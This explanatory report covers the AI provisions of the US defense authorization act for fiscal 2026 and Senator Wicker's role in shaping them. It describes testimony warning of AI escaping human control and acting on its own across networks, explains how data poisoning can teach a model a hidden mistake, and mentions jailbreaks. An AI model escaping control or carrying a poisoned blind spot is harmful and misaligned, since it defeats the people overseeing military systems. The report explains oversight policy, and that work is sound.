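# Artificial intelligence in the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 under Senator Roger Wicker

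## The annual defense bill and Wicker's aims before July 2025

The US Congress sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026, Public Law 119-60, on 18 December 2025. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen provisions on artificial intelligence in it. Many are meant to speed up the adoption of AI across the Defense Department, and others require the department to write standards for evaluating and securing the systems it uses. The Senate Armed Services Committee handled the Senate's work on the act. Its chairman is Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, and its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) is Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island.

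An NDAA creates or continues programs, sets rules for them and authorizes the sums that Congress may later give them, but the money itself comes from separate appropriations bills. The 794-page act for fiscal year 2025, for example, authorized $883.7 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process describes authorized amounts as a fairly reliable guide to what Congress goes on to fund. Because authorization and funding are separate, Congress can order the department to create a new AI team and leave the department to find the staff and money.

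By the time work on the 2026 bill began, Congress had enacted an NDAA for 64 consecutive fiscal years. One reason is that many of the authorities in each act lapse when the fiscal year ends on 30 September, so the department would lose legal powers it relies on if Congress missed a year. The expectation that the bill will pass probably also helps it pass. Members try to attach proposals that could never win floor time alone to a bill that is almost sure to pass, and then have a reason to vote for it. The Congressional Research Service's companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill's structure confirms that committees with no responsibility for defense also attach proposals.

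In the 2019 act, for example, Congress effectively banned the federal government from using equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. Basumallik and colleagues call the NDAA one of the few "must-pass" bills of the year and therefore a key opportunity for AI legislation.

### From markup to signature

The cycle starts with the president's budget request, due in early February, and hearings on it. Markup follows, in which a committee amends a bill and votes to send it to the full chamber. In the Senate committee, each subcommittee starts from a draft by its chairman, known as a mark, and the full committee then amends the results. The full committee's chairman also has a mark, which covers subjects not assigned to any subcommittee. The Congressional Research Service lists these as general defense policy, the organization of the department, relations with foreign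 nations, and acquisition (how the department buys things).

So Wicker had the first draft on buying reform, but probably not on AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill, *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, lists the main AI provisions under cybersecurity, which has its own subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. This suggests the provisions began in his subcommittee, but the public cannot check because the committee generally holds its markups in closed session.

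The committee sends the Senate a bill and a written report. The report gives reasons for each section and often adds instructions to officials. These instructions are not legally binding, but officials generally treat them as orders. On the Senate floor, the bill advances by unanimous consent, so a single senator can delay it, and overcoming an objection can take 60 votes.

The House writes its own version, and both chambers must then pass identical text. Traditionally, a conference committee drawn mostly from the two armed services committees settles the differences. It publishes an explanatory statement that identifies which chamber each provision came from and lists those that were dropped. Each chamber can only accept or reject the result. In late 2025, the negotiators reached their compromise without a formal conference. Once both chambers pass the bill, it goes to the president.

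A chairman therefore has the most influence when he drafts part of the bill and when, months later, he helps decide what stays in the final bill. Between those stages, he has one vote on a committee of 27.

### Whose view is it?

The committee's summary carries the names of both Wicker and Reed on its cover, and its preface lists AI among the technologies "transforming the nature of modern conflict". Wicker had used almost the same sentence in late spring 2025, in an opening statement that his office published as *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing on the Department of the Air Force's Posture and Readiness*. That statement shows that Wicker himself holds this view, whereas the preface alone is poor evidence of it because Reed also signed it.

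The bill's other provisions are likewise evidence of what the committee would accept. Readers who want the chairman's own view have to consult his signed columns, his statements, the bills he sponsors, and any additional views he files with the committee's report.

### What Wicker had said

Before the markup, Wicker had said much about military technology but little about military AI. His longest statement is *21st Century Peace Through Strength*, a plan he released on 29 May 2024 while still ranking member. Its opening page describes the ideas as "solely those of" Wicker. Its main demand, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Sen. Roger Wicker warns significant defense investment needed to counter threats* (2024), was a defense budget of 5% of gross domestic product, up from about 3%.

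As a first step, Wicker asked for an extra $55 billion in fiscal year 2025 and itemized the request. He mentions AI in one sentence of his argument, where he writes that breakthroughs in the field "add to the complexity of the cyber domain". His budget has two lines for AI: $11.5 million for a pilot in depots, shipyards and factories, and $3 million for another in contract administration. Together they make up about 0.026 percent of the extra money.

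Wicker wanted the Air Force to go beyond its cap of 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside piloted fighters, and the Navy to buy small unmanned boats that could operate in swarms. These systems need AI to work, but he argued for them mainly as hardware to buy in quantity and from more than one supplier.

On 19 December 2024, shortly before he took over the committee, Wicker introduced his main legislative project, the FORGED Act (Fostering Reform and Government Efficiency in Defense, S. 5618), together with a white paper, *Restoring Freedom's Forge* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Senator Wicker Announces Pentagon Reform and Innovation Proposal*, 2024). Both are about acquisition. Wicker wanted to repeal hundreds of old regulations and make the department choose commercial products, where they exist, over custom-built ones. He also wanted officials to manage portfolios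 of related programs, so that they would buy a capability instead of committing to one specified item years ahead.

In the white paper, Wicker uses AI as an example of Congress getting in the way. Federal News Network's *Incoming SASC leader outlines plans for acquisition reform* quotes him as writing that Congress had tried to push AI, quantum technology and 5G on the department by "layering demonstrations that are already well within executive authorities and roadmaps". He wrote that the resulting statutes "pile on excessive reporting". He granted that "pilots have their place" but thought there were now so many that they overwhelmed the system.

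This is his most pointed statement before July 2025 about how Congress should legislate on military AI. It is hard to reconcile with his own plan of seven months earlier, which proposed two AI pilots, or with the bill his committee approved seven months later, which ordered the department to set up a new AI team and a new AI task force. He may have changed his mind, or he may have judged these bodies more useful than the ones he had complained about. He may also have accepted colleagues' provisions to keep a large majority together, which is a normal part of a chairman's job.

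As chairman, Wicker continued to focus on procurement. At a hearing on defense innovation on 28 January 2025, he told colleagues, "We need a game changer, and we need it right now," while discussing reforms to the Defense Department's budgeting and acquisition, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript.

Wicker discusses AI most fully in a newspaper-style column of 19 May 2025, *Wicker Helping Maintain America's AI Edge*, which is mostly about civilian life. He mentions cancer screening, self-driving vehicles and students using ChatGPT to write term papers. He acknowledges "difficult questions about privacy and job security" and cites Pope Leo XIV on AI's challenge to human dignity and labor. He also praises the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that punishes people who use AI to make certain pornographic deepfakes.

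Wicker argues in the column that regulation must begin with a "light touch", as it did with the internet, because "if we do not win the AI race, China will". He credits President Trump with blocking a Biden-era rule on the supply of advanced chips, a step he and other Republicans had urged. Apart from the general warning about China, the column's only mention of the military is one sentence about soldiers using AI to analyze enemy activity. It does not discuss how the Defense Department should test, secure or limit the AI it uses.

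Four weeks later, on 16 June, Wicker set out two aims for the bill in *Wicker Outlines Pentagon Reform Plan* (2025): "rebuilding our military and reforming the Pentagon's acquisition practices at the same time". He complained that the department's contracting rulebook had grown from 8 pages after the Second World War to 3,500, and that small firms with good technology had given up on selling to it. The text does not mention AI by name. At the budget hearing on 18 June, he warned that even with an additional $150 billion, total military spending would fall far below 3% of gross domestic product by 2029 (*Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing on the FY26 Defense Budget*, 2025).

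That $150 billion soon became law. In July, Breaking Defense's *Senate NDAA to keep acquisition reform provisions boosting nontraditional defense firms* (2025) reported that Wicker was turning to his other priority and planned to fold the FORGED Act into the NDAA, with changes to ease the largest contractors' worries. AI companies stood to gain, since many of them are the kind of commercial supplier he wanted to bring into defense contracting. But AI would benefit only through procurement, and Wicker had yet to say what he wanted the department to do with the technology.

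### The Defense Department and AI in mid-2025

The Chief Digital and AI Officer is responsible for data and AI across the department. On 25 March 2025, staff from that office, US Cyber Command and DARPA (the department's advanced research agency) briefed the committee's Cybersecurity Subcommittee in private. Three outside witnesses then testified in public. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), lists only two senators as present: Rounds and the subcommittee's ranking member, Jacky Rosen of Nevada. The hearing is a good guide to what the subcommittee had heard before drafting, but not to Wicker's views, because he was not there.

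Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research institute, spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. He warned of a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so good at finding holes in an enemy's defenses that the enemy could not hit back. He also raised the dangers of AI that coaches amateurs in making cyberweapons and AI that escapes human control and acts on its own across networks. He advised tracking what private laboratories can do, experimenting with the technology, and planning for a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

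Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which supplies data and AI systems to the government, said more bluntly that the department "has not launched a new AI program in nearly a decade". He cannot have meant this quite literally, because his own company was then deploying AI agents for two US military commands through a department project called Thunderforge. He complained that the department ran studies and pilots but seldom put AI into wide use. He said it also wasted its data, because the hard drives that recorded how a staff had worked during an exercise were often wiped or left in storage afterward.

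Tadross said China had spent at least $1.2 billion on data labeling in the previous year, while the United States had spent less than $100 million. Scale AI's business includes data labeling, which is a reason for caution about the weight he gave it. He added in an aside that in several earlier acts the committee had "directed, suggested, and tried to require" the department to make its data ready for AI, and that more was still needed. He thus agreed with part of Wicker's complaint, that Congress had kept legislating on AI without getting what it wanted, but he drew the opposite lesson and asked Congress to push harder.

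The third witness, David Ferris of Cohere, which builds language models for businesses and governments, focused the most on cyber operations. He told the senators that AI can find unusual patterns in huge volumes of network data and give early warning of an attack, and that hostile states already use it to automate intrusions and write more convincing phishing messages. He wanted the department to avoid depending on a single cloud or chip supplier. For urgent AI needs, he also suggested raising the $250,000 limit below which contracting officers can buy without a competition.

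Rosen pressed all three on guardrails, and their answers were mostly about testing. Tadross and Ferris warned that models score misleadingly well on public benchmarks, which Tadross attributed to their prior exposure to the questions. Both recommended private tests built around military tasks. Tadross also urged the department to learn by experimenting in low-risk settings. Rounds asked when a human must approve each action and when supervision is enough, citing ship defenses that, once armed, can respond automatically to a missile less than a minute away. Tadross replied that those systems follow clear, fixed triggers, and that giving AI the same freedom to act would require much more evaluation and regular retraining.

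By July the department was buying directly from the leading AI developers. On 14 July 2025, the Chief Digital and AI Officer's organization announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Mintz's *AI Implications In Senate And House Committees' Versions Of FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) gives a ceiling of $200 million for each contract, though the department did not have to spend that much. Doug Matty, who then headed the organization, said the department would use commercial AI in warfighting, intelligence and office systems. The Senate committee had voted on its bill five days before the announcement, too early to respond to it. The House committee, which marked up its bill on 15 July, adopted a proposal by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, for the department to explain the scope and purpose of the contracts by 1 January 2026.

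## What the committee's bill of July 2025 told the Pentagon to do about AI

The Senate Armed Services Committee marked up its bill over two days in July 2025. Only the personnel subcommittee, one of seven, met in public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). The full committee met in closed session on 9 July and voted 26–1 to send the bill to the Senate. It published a 22-page summary on 11 July, as Friedman reported in *Senate bill features strategy on protecting defense critical infrastructure from cyberattacks* (2025). On 15 July Wicker reported the bill, S. 2296, to the Senate, and the committee filed its written report, S. Rept. 119-39.

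In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Wicker said the country faced its most dangerous threat environment since the Second World War and that the bill reflected "the rapidly evolving landscape of war". He credited it with rebuilding the defense industry and with "historic reforms to modernize the Pentagon's budgeting and acquisition operations". Neither he nor Reed mentioned AI, though Reed referred to investment in "technology".

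The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), S. 2296, lists Wicker as its only sponsor. A chairman who reports a committee's original bill becomes its sponsor whatever he thinks of each section, so Wicker's sponsorship of S. 2296 is much weaker evidence of his views than his sponsorship of the FORGED Act.

The committee's AI provisions would create a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models, a task force on AI sandboxes, security rules for the AI the department buys, a group to standardize data, and a plan for AI tools at US Cyber Command. The committee's report also asked for guidance to organize the department's many data and AI projects, according to *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025). Most of the provisions became law in December, some with changes.

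The bill's AI instructions came with little money. *Defense Policy Update* (2025), by the government-relations firm Lewis-Burke Associates, highlights $7 million for the Army's basic research on AI, as the president had requested, and $10 million for examining AI developed abroad. The committee proposed about $879 billion for the whole department.

### A team to assess the department's models

The longest of these provisions is now section 1533. Congress orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team, a temporary body with members from several offices, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer. The enacted text is in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

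Its members represent the department's Chief Information Officer, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the AI, information technology and acquisition chiefs of the military departments. The AI and information technology chiefs of every combatant command and the Joint Staff also send representatives. With three military departments and eleven combatant commands, the group has more than 30 seats if nobody fills two. The people who buy AI, run the networks and use the tools would all have a say, but a group this large may be slow to agree.

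Congress gave the team six duties:

- Write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses.
- Set department-wide guidelines for evaluating models it may use in the future.
- Develop "governance structures" for building, assessing, testing and deploying models.
- Decide what level of assessment a model needs, given the risk of its eventual use.
- Set up ways for different parts of the department to work together on models.
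- Create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI, both military and non-military.

The fourth duty means that one model could need two different assessments. A language model can do limited harm when it wrongly answers questions about travel expenses, but its mistakes could kill people if officers used it to help choose targets. The sixth duty could be the most powerful because an approval process lets someone refuse, though Congress did not say who.

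The framework must cover performance standards, documentation of how developers built a model, testing procedures, compliance with ethical principles, and methods and time periods for validating models. It must also cover security requirements, including those of FedRAMP, the government-wide program for vetting cloud services. The team must determine when the department can rely on another agency's assessment instead of doing its own, which could avoid a lot of duplicated work on popular commercial models.

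Congress chose the topics the framework must cover and left the team to set the standards. For example, the framework must include performance standards, but the law does not specify how often a model may be wrong.

The secretary must also name "functional leads", organizations that lead AI work in their fields. They must have subject expertise and be able to set assessment standards. The Chief Digital and AI Officer is the lead for business systems and gives the whole department guidance on commercial models.

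| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The secretary establishes the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The secretary names the functional leads |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The department completes its assessment of major AI systems |

The secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step. The team closes on 31 December 2030, and the office that takes over its work must report to Congress every year for three years after that. This adds a fair amount of reporting, although the committee's chairman had complained about excessive reporting on AI. The requirement does have an end date, and elsewhere in the July bill the committee told the department to list reporting requirements that had no end date and little value.

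Section 1533 sets no penalty for missing a deadline and provides no money for the team. The committee was tougher on Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, another project of the Chief Digital and AI Officer, which aims to connect the services' sensors and weapons. For that project, it limited funds until the secretary produced a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. The restriction survived as section 1509.

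### Which systems the department must assess

Only "major" AI systems must go through the assessment due by January 2028. A major system must meet three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is high-impact under federal security rules or whose compromise would have a serious adverse effect. It must have at least 500 users in the department each year. It must also support either military operations, training and planning or the department's other functions, a condition that excludes very few systems. Congress exempted systems that are solely in research, development, testing or evaluation.

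For example, a deployed planning tool might have 5,000 users and be connected to a supply network. If an enemy broke into it, units could run out of fuel or ammunition. The tool would meet all three conditions, so the department would have to assess it.

The law does not require the department to assess a more powerful tool that helps 200 specialists plan cyber operations, because it falls 300 users short of the threshold. Yet the tool plainly supports military operations, and a break-in could do as much damage or more. Although the number of users is a reasonable guide to how widely an office tool's mistakes will spread, it poorly reflects the danger of a system that does a great deal of work for a few people.

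In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that the exclusions arguably cover the frontier of the department's own AI work, where the stakes may be highest and monitoring hardest. They accept that Congress had to exclude some systems, but want it to ask how the department will assess them. The team could still apply its framework to smaller systems, since its duties cover all the models the department uses, but it would not have to.

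They also criticize the wording, because Congress did not define "governance structures" or "ultimate use case-based risk" and so will struggle to tell whether the team has delivered them. The long timetable makes this worse. The framework is due almost a year and a half after the law was signed and the assessments more than six months after that, while companies release new frontier models many times a year. By January 2028 the department could be assessing systems that it is about to replace.

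Basumallik and colleagues acknowledge that standards written into law can go out of date quickly and are hard to change. They compare the approach with that of California and New York, which require frontier AI developers to disclose information without setting detailed technical standards. They also note that the team's job is difficult and that Congress sometimes gives agencies deadlines they cannot meet.

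There is a strong case for leaving performance thresholds to the department, because a pass mark that Congress chose in 2025 would probably have been useless by 2027. The undefined terms are harder to defend on these grounds. Congress listed what the assessment framework must contain without fixing any numbers, and it could have done the same for the governance structures and the levels of risk.

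The Senate Armed Services Committee described the team differently in July and December. In July, it wrote that the framework would "ensure oversight through model lineage and accelerate development of unique defense models". Model lineage is the record of which earlier model developers started with, what data they used and what they changed. In its December summary of the final bill, the committee left out lineage and wrote that the team "speeds up development and improves access to AI models".

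Speed was therefore part of the committee's pitch from the beginning, and by December it was most of the pitch. The December summary mentioned oversight only in the team's name. The law is more balanced than either summary. It does not use the word "lineage", but it requires documentation of how developers built each model, and it makes the team responsible for both evaluation and enabling "rapid development or procurement". The new wording shows how the committee wanted to present the team in December. It is not evidence that Wicker had changed his mind about oversight, on which he had said very little.

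### Securing AI against attack

The committee's main security measure became section 1513, which concerns AI that the department buys. Congress told the department to work with industry and academia on a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. The department must then apply the framework to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI, by amending its contracting rules or taking similar action.

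Congress's list of threats includes data poisoning, in which an attacker slips false examples into a model's training data to teach it a hidden mistake. If someone labeled enough photographs of a certain missile launcher as ordinary trucks, an image-recognition model might learn to ignore that launcher while working well on everything else. Adversarial tampering is a broader term for interfering with a system, for example by altering the stored numbers that determine how a finished model behaves, or the software and chips that run it. Ordinary tests can miss both kinds of attack because the testers may never try the case the attacker had in mind.

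The framework must also deal with insiders, such as an employee who copies a model for a foreign government, and with weaknesses in the supply chain. It must build on security rules contractors already know. These include the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's program for checking that contractors protect sensitive information, and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

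Congress required the department to weigh the benefits of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development and deployment before it imposes security requirements on contractors.

Officials might, for example, consider requiring suppliers to keep certain models on computers with no internet connection. This would make the models harder to steal, but it would also delay updates, and a small company might not be able to afford it. The delay is fairly easy to estimate, but the benefit of preventing an attack is much harder to estimate, so even a good-faith comparison could favor speed. Congress did not say how much weight to give each side. Basumallik and colleagues think the section is at least as much about reducing risk as avoiding delay, and they urge Congress to check that the department takes the comparison seriously.

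Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that lobbied for the measure, makes the case for the section in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. It argues that people often overlook hardware and the supply chain in AI security, and that enemies could use weaknesses there to manipulate military AI. In its view, procurement rules give vendors a commercial reason to build in security from the start. This is plausible, since a company that wants defense contracts has to meet the department's terms, but the effect depends on how demanding the framework turns out to be.

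Section 1513 also conflicts with Wicker's own effort to ease requirements on defense contractors. In the same July bill, the committee proposed to exempt nontraditional contractors from numerous business requirements, and Congress later ordered the department to reduce cybersecurity rules that apply only to defense suppliers. The section may add new rules of that kind for AI companies, though the weighing it requires gives officials a reason to keep the burden down.

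The committee also wanted the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy to set up a public-private partnership on threats to AI systems. The partnership was still in the bill that the Senate passed in October, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) does not list it among the enacted measures.

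In section 1512, Congress ordered the department to write a cybersecurity and governance policy for all the AI and machine learning systems it uses, whoever built them. The policy must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's restrictions. It must also protect systems throughout their working lives and provide for staff training, as GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) explains. The department had 180 days to write the policy, until 16 June 2026. An update to Congress on section 1513 was due the same day.

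This policy probably came from the House. GovWin IQ's October list of the two chambers' provisions includes a House section on AI security across the department's operations, while the Senate committee's July summary mentions only a framework for AI that the department procures. The two sections complement each other because the department could expose a contractor's sound model to attack through careless handling, or handle its models carefully but buy one that someone poisoned years earlier.

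### Preparing the workforce

In section 1534, Congress ordered a task force on AI sandboxes, isolated computing environments where more of the department's staff could experiment with AI without affecting operational systems. The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), requires sandboxes that suit everyone from beginners to experts. For example, a supply clerk could use one to learn what mistakes a chatbot makes about spare parts, and an engineer could use one to train a new model.

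Most of the task force's work is coordination. It must find out what users across the department need, list the existing sandboxes and documentation, and match the two. It must also publish guidance for users at every level and save money through shared licenses and contracts. Where possible, it has to simplify the process for getting an "authority to operate", a senior official's formal acceptance of the risks of running a system, which a sandbox needs before it can open.

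This approach fits Wicker's complaint about pilots better than more pilots would have, because the task force starts from what the department already has. Under the committee's version, the Chief Digital and AI Officer and the Chief Information Officer would have led it together. The final law makes the Chief Digital and AI Officer the sole chair and the Chief Information Officer a member, so one official now heads both the sandbox task force and the assessment team. The law set deadlines of 1 April 2026 for creating the task force and 1 August for briefing Congress on its goals. The task force closes on 1 January 2030.

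Basumallik and colleagues praise the attention to training, since sandboxes often serve only developers and testers. Their main concern is that Congress said little about how a successful experiment should move into regular use. Dan Tadross of Scale AI had made much the same complaint to the Cybersecurity Subcommittee in March. Having more people try AI will not fix this by itself, because someone also has to decide when a tool is ready and pay for it.

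Section 1515 adds AI to the department's cybersecurity training. GovWin IQ's January article lists the section as new to the final bill, but its October list includes a House provision that would have added AI to the annual cybersecurity course. This section therefore probably came from the House too, so it is poor evidence of what the Senate committee wanted in July.

In July the committee proposed extending the Cyber Excepted Service to the department's entire cyber workforce. This personnel system lets the department hire and pay civilian cyber specialists outside the usual civil service rules. The December summary mentions only "additional critical roles" and higher pay, which suggests that the negotiators settled for less. The changes are not specific to AI, but the department needs people who understand both AI and network security, and it competes with technology companies to hire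 them.

### Shared data and Cyber Command's tools

Section 1504 creates a working group on data ontologies, which are shared definitions of the items in a database and how they relate to each other. If the Army records a "vehicle" and the Navy records the same truck as a "platform", software may count it twice or fail to find it. The group is supposed to help the department combine and share its data, building on earlier work with the intelligence agencies. This responds to Tadross's complaints about the department's data.

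In July the committee told Cyber Command to draw up a roadmap for working with industry and universities on AI-enabled cyber tools. According to Lewis-Burke Associates, the roadmap would have covered both attack and defense, and Cyber Command would have worked on it with the department's senior AI research officials. The December summary no longer lists the roadmap, and the Congressional Research Service's account of the law doesn't list it either.

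Congress did enact a more modest check on the same work. Section 1542 now requires the yearly review of Cyber Command's budget responsibilities to examine the command's AI investments and whether they match the milestones in the department's existing plan for using AI in cyber operations.

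## What survived the House–Senate negotiation, September to December 2025

The House passed its bill on 10 September 2025 by 231 votes to 196, a much closer result than the 55–2 vote in its armed services committee in July. The Senate had begun debating its own bill, S. 2296, on 4 September, when Wicker proposed a substitute amendment to replace the committee's text with a longer version of it that added other senators' proposals. On 9 October, during a federal government shutdown, the Senate accepted the substitute with changes and passed the bill 77–20.

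The leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated a compromise without a formal conference, as they had for three of the previous four annual bills, according to the Congressional Research Service. They wrote it as an amendment to S. 1071, a bill to remove one man's remains from a military cemetery in Texas. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that they released the text on 7 December, though the Congressional Research Service gives the date as 8 December. The House approved the amended bill 312–112 on 10 December, and the Senate approved it 77–20 on 17 December. President Trump signed it the next day.

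### Where the AI measures came from

The House committee's July draft was more exploratory than the Senate's, as MeriTalk reported. It required the department to survey the AI it could use in targeting and operations, with the aim of limiting collateral damage, and to brief Congress by 1 April 2026. It also called for 2 to 12 projects using generative AI for national security. The Senate committee wanted new bodies to write standards. The difference was one of emphasis, because the House draft also had sections on securing the department's AI and on AGI.

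GovWin IQ found that nearly all the AI provisions in the House and Senate drafts reached the final text. It counted almost three times as many AI measures as in the previous year's act. The negotiators dropped the House's generative AI projects and a Senate plan to speed up an AI platform for early warning in missile defense.

The table shows where the main measures appeared. A question mark means the origin is not established, and "probably" means the measure was in the committee bill on which Wicker based his substitute.

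| Measure | Committee bill | Senate-passed bill | House bill | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model assessment team | Yes | Probably | ? | Section 1533 |
| AI sandbox task force | Yes | Probably | ? | Section 1534 |
| Security rules for AI the department buys | Yes | Probably | ? | Section 1513 |
| Security policy for AI the department uses | ? | ? | Yes | Section 1512 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | ? | Yes | Yes | Section 1535 |
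| Ban on DeepSeek and related AI | ? | ? | ? | Section 1532 |
| Notice of autonomous weapons waivers | ? | ? | ? | Section 1061 |
| AI research institutes | ? | ? | ? | Section 224 |
| AI rules for intelligence agencies | ? | ? | ? | Sections 6601–6604 |
| Priority for US chip buyers (GAIN AI Act) | No | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Generative AI projects | ? | ? | Yes | Dropped |

GovWin IQ labels the DeepSeek ban, the institutes and section 6602 as carried over from at least one chamber's bill, and sections 6601 and 6603 as new. These labels are only a rough guide, because GovWin IQ appears to have made a mistake about section 1515.

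### A steering committee for AGI

Section 1535, which creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, is the most forward-looking of the measures missing from the Senate committee's July summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied on both chambers' versions, traces it to section 1626 of the Senate bill and section 235 of the House bill.

The committee has two co-chairs: the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-highest military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the Chief Digital and AI Officer. The Secretary of Defense had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee.

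The committee's first job is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" today, including those that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI. Congress named candidates including frontier models, AI agents, "world models" (which learn to predict how an environment behaves) and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

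The committee must also assess how US adversaries may use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop ways to defend against it. It must study how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect future commanders, and whether people could still override it. Finally, it must write a strategy with ethical and technical guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place, though only "to the extent practical".

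Much of this resembles the advice that Jim Mitre of RAND gave the Cybersecurity Subcommittee in March, but he also asked for plans for responding to a loss of control over AI. The section covers that danger only indirectly, through human override and the general duty to reduce risks.

Congress did not define AGI in the final act, although an earlier version of the bill described it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The committee can therefore work on powerful systems without first settling whether they count as AGI, but it can also put off hard decisions by concluding that AGI is still some way off.

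The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee must meet at least every three months, and it closes on 31 December 2027. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget.

Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could turn out well or badly. It could push the department to prepare for advanced AI, because programs there compete fiercely for leaders' attention and a deadline from Congress helps an issue get noticed. The department has used similar committees to spur work on software modernization and autonomous systems.

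The committee could also become a formality. It might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its busy members could send junior staff, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult disagreements. After the report, the committee will exist for another 11 months without having to produce anything else. Unlike the model assessment team, it does not have to brief Congress along the way.

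The lack of staff makes the pessimistic reading more plausible, since forecasting AI takes people who can work on it regularly. The best safeguard is probably the public report, because outside experts can tell Congress if the committee produces only generalities.

### Chinese AI and autonomous weapons

Section 1532 bans the department from using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Accounts differ on how much further the ban goes. The Congressional Research Service says the ban also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kraus writes that the outright ban covers only DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder, and that the secretary is required only to consider restrictions on other foreign AI. Those restrictions could apply to companies that are based in an adversary nation or under its influence, support the Chinese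 military, or appear on a US government screening list.

Kraus's account is more detailed, and it fits the section's title, "Guidance and Prohibition on Use of Certain Artificial Intelligence". On his reading, the department could choose not to restrict a model from another Chinese company, whereas on the wider reading it would need a waiver to use one.

The secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, and for military activities that support national security work such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. The research exception is sensible, because the department cannot learn what a Chinese model can do, or how to defeat it, without running it. The exception for military activities is broader, and Congress is relying on the secretary not to use it for convenience.

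Section 1061 concerns waivers of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This allows a person to assess the situation and decide to launch a weapon that then works by itself.

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews if there is an "urgent military need".

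Section 1061 requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the department expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

The 2024 act already required the department to brief Congress on changes to the directive, and the 2025 act required a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Under the new section, members will hear about a waiver within weeks rather than in a yearly report, but they still cannot veto it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that Congress did not ask for an update if a waiver outlasts its expected end, so an emergency exception could become long-term without Congress being told.

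### Research institutes and the intelligence agencies

GovWin IQ describes section 224 as an order to set up one or more National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institutes for research and development.

Sections 6601 to 6604 are in the Intelligence Authorization Act, a separate part of the law that the House and Senate intelligence committees negotiated. They are even weaker evidence of Wicker's views than the defense sections are.

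Section 6601 orders the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments. Section 6602 requires intelligence agencies to look for AI systems they can share, and requires each agency to track how well its own AI performs. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, this tracking should include testing systems in real-world conditions, deciding in advance what would lead an agency to retrain or retire a system, and recording where training data came from when that information is readily available.

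Section 6603 requires testing standards for common uses of AI and addresses publicly available models that agencies run on classified networks. The tests must cover safety, fairness and lawfulness as well as performance. The two intelligence committees also recommended that agencies avoid any public model found to contain information about Americans that its vendor obtained unlawfully. Section 6604 removes DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

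### Chips for American buyers first

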